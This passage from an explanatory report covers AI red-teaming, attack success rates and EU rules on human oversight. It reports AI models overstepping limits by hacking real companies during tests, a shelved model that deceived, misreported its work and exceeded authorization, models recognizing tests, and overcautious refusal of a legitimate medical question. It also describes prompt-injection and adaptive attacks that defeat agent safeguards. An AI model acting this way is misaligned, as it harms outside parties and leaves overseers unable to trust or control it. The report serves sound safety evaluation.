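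| No recommendation | One experiment, on biased advice | Right advice may have less influence |
| One-click hold | One large experiment, by Beck and colleagues | Someone else has to find the right answer |
| Second decision | Some: two studies, and a gain that depends on different blind spots | Twice the labor, and more needless holds |
| Planted invoices | **Unproven**, though useful for measuring the catch rate | Time spent on false cases |
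| Practice without AI | **Unproven** | Time spent on old cases |

The screen leaves out several common features. It has no long account of the AI's reasoning, because the clerk can check the documents faster than read one. It has no "what if" questions, which people liked more than the results justified, and no bonus for accuracy. It would show a confidence percentage only if the company had tested it on its own invoices and found that it separated right answers from wrong ones.

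If each clerk spends four minutes on a payment, the two clerks need a little over three hours a month to check 25 payments like this one. Applying the same procedure to 2,000 routine invoices would take about 267 hours. Most of that time would go on invoices with nothing wrong, and reviewers stop looking for errors when they rarely find any.

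## How is an AI tool red-teamed, and what do the results show?

To red-team an AI tool, testers try to make it fail in harmful ways, then grade the failures and rank them by severity. Published exercises have found failures in most of the tools they tested. The failure rates they report are harder to interpret because they depend on how many tries the testers had and what they counted as a failure.

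The term "red team" comes from military practice and computer security. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a red team as a group that plans and carries out attacks on an organization's systems, sometimes while a "blue team" responds. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's chatbots to produce offensive or harmful text. They rated about 35% of their attempts as successful.

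### How it differs from accuracy tests and audits

An accuracy test uses cases that resemble ordinary work, so its error rate estimates how often the tool will be wrong in practice. Red-teamers look for cases the tool gets wrong. A hospital's AI assistant might make mistakes on 2% of ordinary messages but on 20% of the messages that clinicians make awkward on purpose. Only the 2% figure can serve as the AI's error rate in the review formula.

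An audit checks a tool, or the organization running it, against a written standard such as a privacy law. An auditor could confirm, without sending the assistant a message, that the hospital keeps proper records and has red-teamed the assistant.

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they measure only harms somebody has already thought of. A red team can discover new harms and test the whole product. In one video-processing application, Microsoft's team found an outdated piece of ordinary software that could let an attacker reach internal systems, which a test of the AI model alone would have missed.

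People use the term "red-teaming" loosely. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, a physician-led red-teaming study from 2025, put 222 patients' questions to four chatbots and rated 5% to 13% of each chatbot's answers unsafe. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* tested chatbots on a predefined set of questions about nerve pain from diabetes and found 5% to 15% of answers unsafe or potentially unsafe. The rates aren't directly comparable because the questions differed. Although the first study is described as red-teaming, its method looks closer to ordinary testing than to an attack. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) argues that it is often unclear what companies and regulators mean by the term, and that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

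### An exercise on a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that reads patients' messages, suggests whether each needs an answer now, today or this week, and drafts a reply. A nurse reviews the suggested urgency and the draft, and can accept or change either one.

The red team should start by listing the harms the assistant could cause. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend this because a team that starts from attack techniques may find weaknesses that hardly matter. The worst harm here would be the assistant marking an emergency "this week". It might also reveal one patient's test results to another, rate the same symptoms as less urgent when the patient's name changes, or follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a message.

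Finding these harms takes different kinds of testers. Emergency doctors know which symptoms are easy to underestimate, and security specialists know how an outsider might reach the records. Patients describe their symptoms in ways that staff might not think of, and software can generate thousands of variations on a message. Leaving out a group can leave some harms untested. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, never tried to misuse the models' ability to write computer code. Some testers should also behave like ordinary users. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it.

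Before testing starts, the team has to define failure in terms that graders can apply consistently, such as "marks a message 'this week' when two emergency doctors say it needs an answer today." "Unsafe advice" would leave too much to each grader's judgment. The testers then run each message several times, because the assistant's answers can vary, and record the assistant's version and settings. To test for bias, they change only the patient's name or another personal detail and compare the answers.

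Two clinicians grade each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. Software can handle simpler grading, such as spotting hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less reliable in specialized fields like medicine.

The team then ranks the failures by severity as well as frequency. The results might look like this:

| Failure | Failures in 200 tries | Likely harm | Priority |
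|---|---|---|---|
| Marks a heart attack "this week" when the patient plays down the pain | 6 | Death | Fix before release |
| Includes another patient's test result in a reply | 2 | Serious loss of privacy | Fix before release |
| Gives messages in Spanish less urgency than the same messages in English | 18 | Delayed treatment | Fix before release |
| Writes a longer reply than the nurse asked for | 70 | Wasted time | Fix later |

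The most frequent failure is ranked last because it does the least harm. The final report should give these counts, the definition of failure, the version tested and anything the team did not test, such as messages from children.

These tests cover only the assistant, but the hospital also needs to know whether the nurse would notice a failure. The team can test this by planting errors in a test inbox, such as 40 emergencies marked with the wrong priority. If nurses missed 16 of the 40 (40%), and an accuracy test had shown that the assistant underrates 10% of real emergencies, about 4% of real emergencies would still have the wrong priority after review. Anthropic's coding experiment was a test of this kind.

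### What clinicians found in medical chatbots

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise much like the hospital's. The 80 participants worked in groups that each included at least one doctor and one computing specialist. They wrote 376 difficult but realistic prompts, which the researchers gave to four versions of ChatGPT. Two medical students graded each answer, and a third broke ties. They counted an answer as inappropriate if it was unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or if it revealed private information.

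Of the 1,504 answers, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate. The rate varied by task, and the tasks with the most failures weren't the most dangerous:

| Task | Answers | Inappropriate | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plans | 448 | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| Patient communication | 280 | 20.7% | 3.2% |
| Summarizing text | 172 | 22.7% | 4.7% |
| Fact checking | 280 | 23.9% | 1.8% |

Treatment plans had the lowest overall failure rate of any task but the highest rate of unsafe answers. A hospital that looked only at the overall rate would have concluded that treatment plans were the safest use.

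Factual errors were the most common problem, appearing in 156 answers, followed by bias in 101. One answer gave a due date of November 30 for a pregnancy dated from September 1, about six months too early. Other errors were harder to spot. One answer cited three real scientific references, but none supported its advice. Chang and colleagues found that inappropriate answers tended to be subtle and slow to verify, so a reviewer in a hurry may miss them.

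Newer versions did not always do better. GPT-3.5 failed on 25.8% of the prompts, GPT-4 on 16.5% and the later GPT-4o on about 20%. For 81 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer and at least one newer version did not. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because each version answered each prompt only once. The exercise was also limited to one university and to English, and the newest version tested dates from 2024.

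*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health chatbot, which patients use directly, on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of the emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It recognized classic emergencies such as stroke, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

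When a case included someone playing down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high, which would raise a 10% chance to about 57%. The study found no significant effect of race or gender. It tested deliberately chosen cases, so the 52% doesn't measure how often the chatbot underrates emergencies among actual users. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists children's care, medication safety and languages other than English as areas for further work.

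### Three success rates from one competition

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, but there are several ways to count an attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in March and April 2025 in which nearly 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 AI models. The agents had simulated tools and worked in 44 scenarios, each with rules that the attackers tried to make them break. The UK AI Security Institute and AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the competition. Automated graders judged the attacks, and government experts could rule on appeals.

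The results support three very different rates:

| What counts as one try | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt | About 3.4% (62,000 of 1.8 million) |
| One session with an agent | 12.7% on average |
| One type of rule-breaking, with all the attempts made during the competition | 100% for every model |

The rates diverge because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

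1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently had a 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 97% chance in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some scenarios are much harder than others, but a low success rate per attempt can still leave a high risk over many attempts. A company whose agent reads messages from strangers has to assume that some strangers will keep trying.

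The researchers also built a test set from attacks that had worked in the competition. With one attempt per type of rule-breaking, these attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the types, depending on the model. With ten attempts per type, the figure approached 100% for most models. These results show how well attacks already known to work can be reused, but they overstate how often a typical new attack would succeed.

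Attacks hidden in material that the agent read, such as an email or web page, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A hospital that tested its assistant only by chatting with it would miss the type of attack that succeeded more often. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack, although all the models tested are now more than a year old.

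### Who decides what counts as a success

People often disagree about whether an attack has worked. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the crowdworkers' conversations. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, depending on the scale and whether the original attacker's rating counted.

Automated graders disagree too. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then had eight automated graders judge the same 1,040 answers from two older models. These are the results from one human grader and two of the automated ones:

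| Grader | Attacks that succeeded on Llama 2 | Attacks that succeeded on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A researcher could conclude that Llama 3 is safer using the HarmBench classifier, or the opposite using OpenAI Moderation. The human grader found little difference in safety. The HarmBench classifier missed many answers containing fake news or fake reviews, while OpenAI's tool flagged refusals as harmful, mostly when the request was about bombs or other weapons. The human labels came from a single researcher, so they are useful for comparison but not definitive.

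Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing and the grading measures it accurately. Comparing one system's rate after a single attempt with another's best result from 50 attempts is like comparing the two-year survival rate for one drug with the three-year rate for another, and a larger sample wouldn't fix either comparison.

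A tool can also achieve a low attack success rate by being less useful. In Ganguli and colleagues' exercise, the models that were hardest to attack tended to avoid harm by being evasive. A medical assistant that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero. In Chang and colleagues' exercise, GPT-4 refused to help with the dose of an antidepressant for a 92-year-old woman, and the graders counted this as a failure. Reports of an attack success rate should also give the share of legitimate requests that the tool refuses.

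### No successes in 720 attempts

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested coding agents in 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions to do something harmful, such as leak private data. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation but did not see the scenarios beforehand. Each scenario ran ten times per model, for 720 attempts per model. No attempt succeeded against any of three Claude models using auto mode, Anthropic's automated check. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used a similar check in Codex.

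Zero successes doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the rate is p and the n attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| What counts as independent | n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 720 | 0.4% |
| Every scenario | 72 | 4% |

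The first row is calculated as if the tenth run of a scenario were as informative as a run of a new one. It probably isn't, because a model that has resisted the same attack nine times is likely to resist it again. The second row is calculated as if ten runs revealed no more than one. The appropriate bound lies between the two, and 4% is the cautious choice. Adding new scenarios would lower it, while more runs of the same 72 would do little.

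Repetition also makes the OpenAI figure harder to interpret. A rate of 5.83% is 42 successes in 720 attempts. Those successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42, which would mean very different levels of risk. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded but not how many scenarios had a successful attempt.

The calculation also treats the 72 scenarios as a random sample of the attacks that users will face, when real attackers choose whatever works. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show what someone could achieve by tuning attacks on the newer models. The test also left out the safeguards built into both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of its check by the time Anthropic published the results.

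The evaluation provides little evidence of how much auto mode helps, because the latest Claude models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. With permission checks switched off, the average attack success rate was 0.09%. OpenAI's check made a much larger measured difference, since the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol without it was 19.03%.

### When testing does harm

Red-teaming can harm the people who do it, since they may spend hours reading disturbing material. Ganguli and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about this, let them choose topics they could tolerate, and surveyed reviewers about their wellbeing. Most enjoyed the work. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that testers be able to stop when they need to and have access to mental health support.

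Tests of AI agents can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. They were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

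In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs involved, it recognized that the company's systems were real and carried on. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. In the third, an internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

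These events occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them in late July. It had begun the review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second major AI company that month to report such hacks.

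Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to the test setup, not to the models pursuing goals of their own. It says the harm could have been prevented or made less likely by checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran, and giving clearer instructions about which systems were off limits. An instruction is the weakest of these protections, for the same reason that an approval rule in a chat is weaker than a gate. The models had already been told in their prompt that they could not reach the internet, and this made some of them more willing to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

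## Does red-teaming make a tool safer in use?

A 2026 pilot on Anthropic's auto mode suggests that red-teaming can help developers protect an AI tool against attacks they have never seen. There is much less evidence that red-teaming reduces failures in everyday use.

### What would count as proof

The most convincing evidence would be a lower failure rate among real users. Suppose a hospital's assistant underrates 10% of emergencies, then 5% after its developer fixes the faults a red team found. In the review formula, e has halved for emergencies. But a change in the patients could also explain the drop, so the hospital would need to run both versions over the same period and randomly assign each message to one of the versions.

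It is easier to test whether the fixed tool resists attacks. The value of that test depends on where the attacks come from.

| Test after the fix | What a good result means | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks that led to the fix | The known faults are gone | Whether a slightly different attack works |
| Attacks withheld from the developer | The fix covers more than the examples | Whether someone who studies the fix can get around it |
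| New attacks designed to beat the fix | The fix resists determined attackers | How often the tool fails in ordinary use |
| A randomized comparison in ordinary use | The tool fails less often for its users | Failures too rare to appear |

Re-running known attacks proves little because a developer can block them one by one. If a red team reports 50 successful attacks and the developer blocks those exact messages, their success rate falls from 100% to zero, even if changing one word would make every attack work again.

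The rate can also fall when the developer has fixed nothing. A model's answers vary, so an attack that worked once may not work every time. If each of the 50 attacks works 40% of the time, about 20 will succeed when the red team tries them again on the unchanged tool. Known attacks are still worth keeping, because rerunning them can reveal whether a later update has brought back an old fault.

### Finding, fixing and testing again

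Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in auto mode, the automated check that allows or blocks a coding agent's actions. Anthropic describes a three-step cycle:

1. **Find.** Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and looked for ones that the check missed. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures.
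2. **Fix.** Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations. Anthropic then changed the check, mainly by giving it more information about the agent's surroundings.
3. **Verify.** Apollo tested the changed check on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

Whether a fix helps against new attacks depends on the kind of fix. An agent's command to upload code can be routine if the destination is private but a serious leak if it is public. The check now looks up whether the destination is public, which should help with any attack that sends code to a public place, including attacks that Apollo never showed to Anthropic.

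On the withheld attacks, the changed check caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over the shared and withheld attacks together, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the withheld set. If that also started at 12%, 1,000 withheld attacks would divide like this:

| | Attacks | Missed after the fix |
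|---|---|---|
| Missed before the fix | 120 | 60 |
| Caught before the fix | 880 | About 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | About 78 (7.8%) |

In this example, after the fix, the check caught 60 attacks it had previously missed and missed 18 it had previously caught. The 18 newly missed attacks are a drawback of the fix, but the difference between the two numbers helps to show that it worked. If the check's decisions had merely varied from one run to the next, the two numbers would have been about equal.

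Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not the share of harmful actions that the check misses in real use. Anthropic also published the result itself, without saying how many attacks there were or whether the changed check blocked more harmless actions. If it did, it could have missed fewer attacks just by blocking more actions of every kind.

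Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic acted on Apollo's recommendations, but gives no figures. Apollo also has a commercial interest, since it sells a monitoring product for AI agents. The paper is most useful on the choices that remain difficult, such as when a check should step in. Blocking an agent as soon as it writes a risky change will stop many changes that would never have done harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to stop it.

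### Attackers who adapt

Withheld attacks are a harder test than known ones, but real attackers can study a defense and look for a way around it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses for language models against attackers who did this. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

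Two of the defenses tried to keep the model focused on its user's request when it read text from strangers. Success rates were as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks but above 95% for both defenses with adaptive attacks. People as well as software could beat these defenses. In an online competition, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

Many developers test their defenses on published collections of old attacks. Those attacks worked on earlier models, and a developer may have built the defense with the same collection in mind. A near-zero attack success rate is then weak evidence that the defense will stop new attacks.

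The defenses may still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much work that would take. A defense that fails against a well-equipped expert may still stop a casual attacker. The researchers also tested each defense separately, while a product can combine several.

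Auto mode had resisted every attack in Trajectory Labs' evaluation, but in an outside researcher's tests, its check allowed an agent to start a malicious program. Willison (2026) described these tests on August 27, 13 days after auto mode became the default. In a few runs, the agent noticed the problem and tried to stop the program, but the check blocked its command. Willison agrees with the researcher that agents at risk of attack should run in an isolated environment with limited network access.

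### Is it "security theater"?

Feffer and Sinha based their criticism partly on six red-teaming exercises, most run by AI companies, on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude. All six found harmful or risky behavior, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Companies often gave few details of their fixes and had no standard way to report improvements, so outsiders could rarely tell whether the fixes had worked.

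Part of the difficulty is who does the testing. A company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to release the tool. An outside team may be more willing to recommend a block but usually has no power to enforce one.

Researchers may also concentrate on the wrong harms. Of the 104 papers in Feffer and Sinha's survey, 69 dealt only with harms whose seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that almost everyone would want to prevent, such as leaks of private information.

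The same six exercises are also evidence for red-teaming, because in every one the testers found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The "theater" charge is therefore about how companies and regulators present red-teaming, not whether red teams find anything.

Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that some skepticism is healthy, and respond with Microsoft's experience. That experience is good evidence that red teams find real faults, but finding them is only the first step of the cycle. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) takes a middle position, treating red-teaming as a small part of a larger set of tools and arguing that current exercises focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models.

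### A test that stopped a release

In September 2026, internal tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization or for reporting its work to the user.

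Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had also improved by becoming less "lazy" on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. An agent that keeps trying when blocked gets more work done, but it is also more likely to get past the obstacle in a way nobody approved.

The decision shows that a company will sometimes act on bad test results, even at a commercial cost, which none of Feffer and Sinha's six cases showed. It is weaker evidence for red-teaming in particular, because Rai and Mint describe the tests only as internal, and the tests may have included ordinary evaluations. Also, nobody can measure the harm the shelved model would have done.

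OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them after a pause.

The successor still has a related weakness. OpenAI's safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. The two performed similarly on most tests of whether they act as people intend, but the successor was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It may still be better than the shelved model, which this comparison doesn't include.

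### What red-teaming can't show

Red-teamers look for difficult cases, so they can't tell how often a tool will fail in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests a method for estimating that rate. Researchers have a new model continue real conversations that users had with an earlier model, then count how often the new one misbehaves. After release, they compare the predicted rate with the actual one.

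They also tried two simpler forecasts. One used the new model's failure rate on difficult prompts selected from real use, and the other assumed that the previous model's rate would continue. The table shows in how many categories of misbehavior the simulation came closer to the actual rate:

| Change in the actual rate after release | Simulation beat difficult prompts | Simulation beat the previous model's rate |
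|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5-fold | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| At least 1.5-fold | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |

When the rate changed little, the simpler forecasts were usually as good as the simulation or better. The simulation did best when the rate changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning. The comparisons cover few categories, though, and conversations with an old model can't include uses that people will discover only with the new one.

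A red team also can't report harms that nobody thought to look for, and time limits make this worse. In the exercises that Feffer and Sinha examined, crowdworkers and visitors to a live event had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months. The crowdworkers and visitors tended to stay with the kinds of harm that were easy to produce. If a report lists no failures in some area, the testers may never have tried it, so Feffer and Sinha want reports to list the important risks that a team knowingly left out.

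A model that passes one test may fail a similar one. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite trend in a different test. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorized attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests measured different behavior, so neither result refutes the other, but a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would have had no reason to expect the institute's finding.

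The institute also noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized the simulation. This could become a more general problem for testers. According to OpenAI's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even a well-designed exercise will make it look safer than it is.

Finally, a red-teaming result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI found that it had become easier to prompt its GPT-6.2 models into giving forbidden answers, so it adjusted how they handle high-risk requests. A company that had red-teamed the previous version and then switched models would not have seen this change in its own results.

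### Repeated tests and incident reports

Testing again after each important change keeps red-teaming results from going out of date. Apollo Research plans to retest automated checks whenever a developer releases a new version, or when the models the checks monitor become riskier. Developers can update a check without releasing a new model, so a model's release date is a poor guide to when to test. Re-running old attacks is an easy way to begin, but each round also needs new ones.

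Incident reports can reveal harms the testers didn't think of. At the hospital, a useful report would include which version of the assistant was running, what it suggested, what the nurse saw and decided, and what happened to the patient. The red team could then turn the case into a new test, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a framework for investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act against people's intentions, along with six initial reports.

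The hospital can't calculate a failure rate from reports unless it also records how often people use the tool. Five underrated emergencies would be a 1% failure rate among 500, but 10% among 50. Reports also leave out failures that nobody notices, as happened at first with the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. The hospital could find some of the unnoticed failures by having clinicians re-examine a random sample of ordinary messages each month.

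None of these studies establishes that red-teaming leads to fewer incidents. Feffer and Sinha surveyed how people red-team, Nasr and colleagues measured whether defenses fail, and the Apollo pilot counted synthetic attacks. Comparing incident rates for tools already on the market could mislead, because developers may red-team their riskiest tools most thoroughly.

A randomized trial would avoid that problem but would have to be very large. Suppose an assistant makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 messages, and red-teaming cuts this to one in 20,000. Researchers would need about 470,000 messages for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to find the serious mistakes among those messages, about 47 from the original version and 24 from the red-teamed one.

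## What does the law require of human review, and who answers for mistakes?

Laws on human review mostly require that a person be able to disagree with an AI system, but rarely require evidence that the person catches its mistakes. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules and divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

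Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design these systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose of this oversight, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

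Paragraph 3 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build a safeguard into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants could build in a button that reverses a rejection and also instruct employers to have a manager read a sample of rejected applications.

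Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the people overseeing it to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Clause | What the person must be able to do | Example for the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that it often misreads foreign qualifications |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to follow a ranking without checking it |
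| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| 4(d) | Ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Interview someone the software ranked last |
| 4(e) | Interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, leaving it in a safe state | Halt a batch before the rejection emails go out |

None of these clauses requires a human in the loop in the strict sense. A person must be able to override an output, but the output can take effect before anyone reviews it.

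Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. A recital (an explanatory passage) that Mishcon de Reya reproduces allows both people to work for the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. The word "separately" suggests that each person should examine the match themselves, but the paragraph doesn't explicitly forbid the second from seeing the first one's verdict.

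EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. This exception can remove the second check in settings where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months in most cases, and tell people when it uses a system listed in the Act's Annex III to make or assist decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

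"Support" could be the most important requirement in the list, because a trained reviewer with the power to overrule a system still needs time to examine each case. The article sets no minimum review time and no limit on cases per reviewer.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways a regulator could test compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist for the hiring software might ask whether an override button exists and whether managers attended a course. An experiment could plant unfair rejections and count how many the managers reversed. An employer could pass the checklist but fail the experiment, because the button and the course don't show that anyone notices a bad ranking.

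### Legislating against a bias

Article 14 is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias, but it requires only that reviewers be able to stay aware of it, which is easier to arrange than preventing it. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew their aid could fail, and they still followed most of its wrong directives.

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the clause places the duty mainly on providers, although some causes of the bias depend on the deployer. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides whether a caseworker has two minutes or 20 for each file.

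Enforcement is difficult too. If a manager accepts an unfair rejection, an investigator can't easily tell whether the manager deferred to the software, made the same misjudgment independently or was short of time. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers and deployers have to keep up with it. This would at least give an investigator something more concrete to check than a person's state of mind.

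Those standards are late, which is one reason that none of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, cites delays to the standards and to the national bodies that will check compliance. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
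|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that employees working with AI knew enough about it. They now have to help employees develop that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

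### Mandatory adversarial testing

Since August 2, 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The testing must aim to identify and reduce such risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

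Article 55 requires state-of-the-art methods but sets no maximum attack success rate. A developer can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice or by showing the Commission that it has met the duty in another way. Confidentiality rules cover the documents the Commission receives, so outsiders may not be able to check what the testers tried or whether the fixes worked.

The duty in Article 55 also falls on the model's developer, not on every organization that builds a product with the model. A hospital could connect a thoroughly tested model to its patient records and introduce a new weakness, such as one patient's results appearing in a reply to another, and Article 55 wouldn't require the hospital to look for it.

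### When a score counts as a decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

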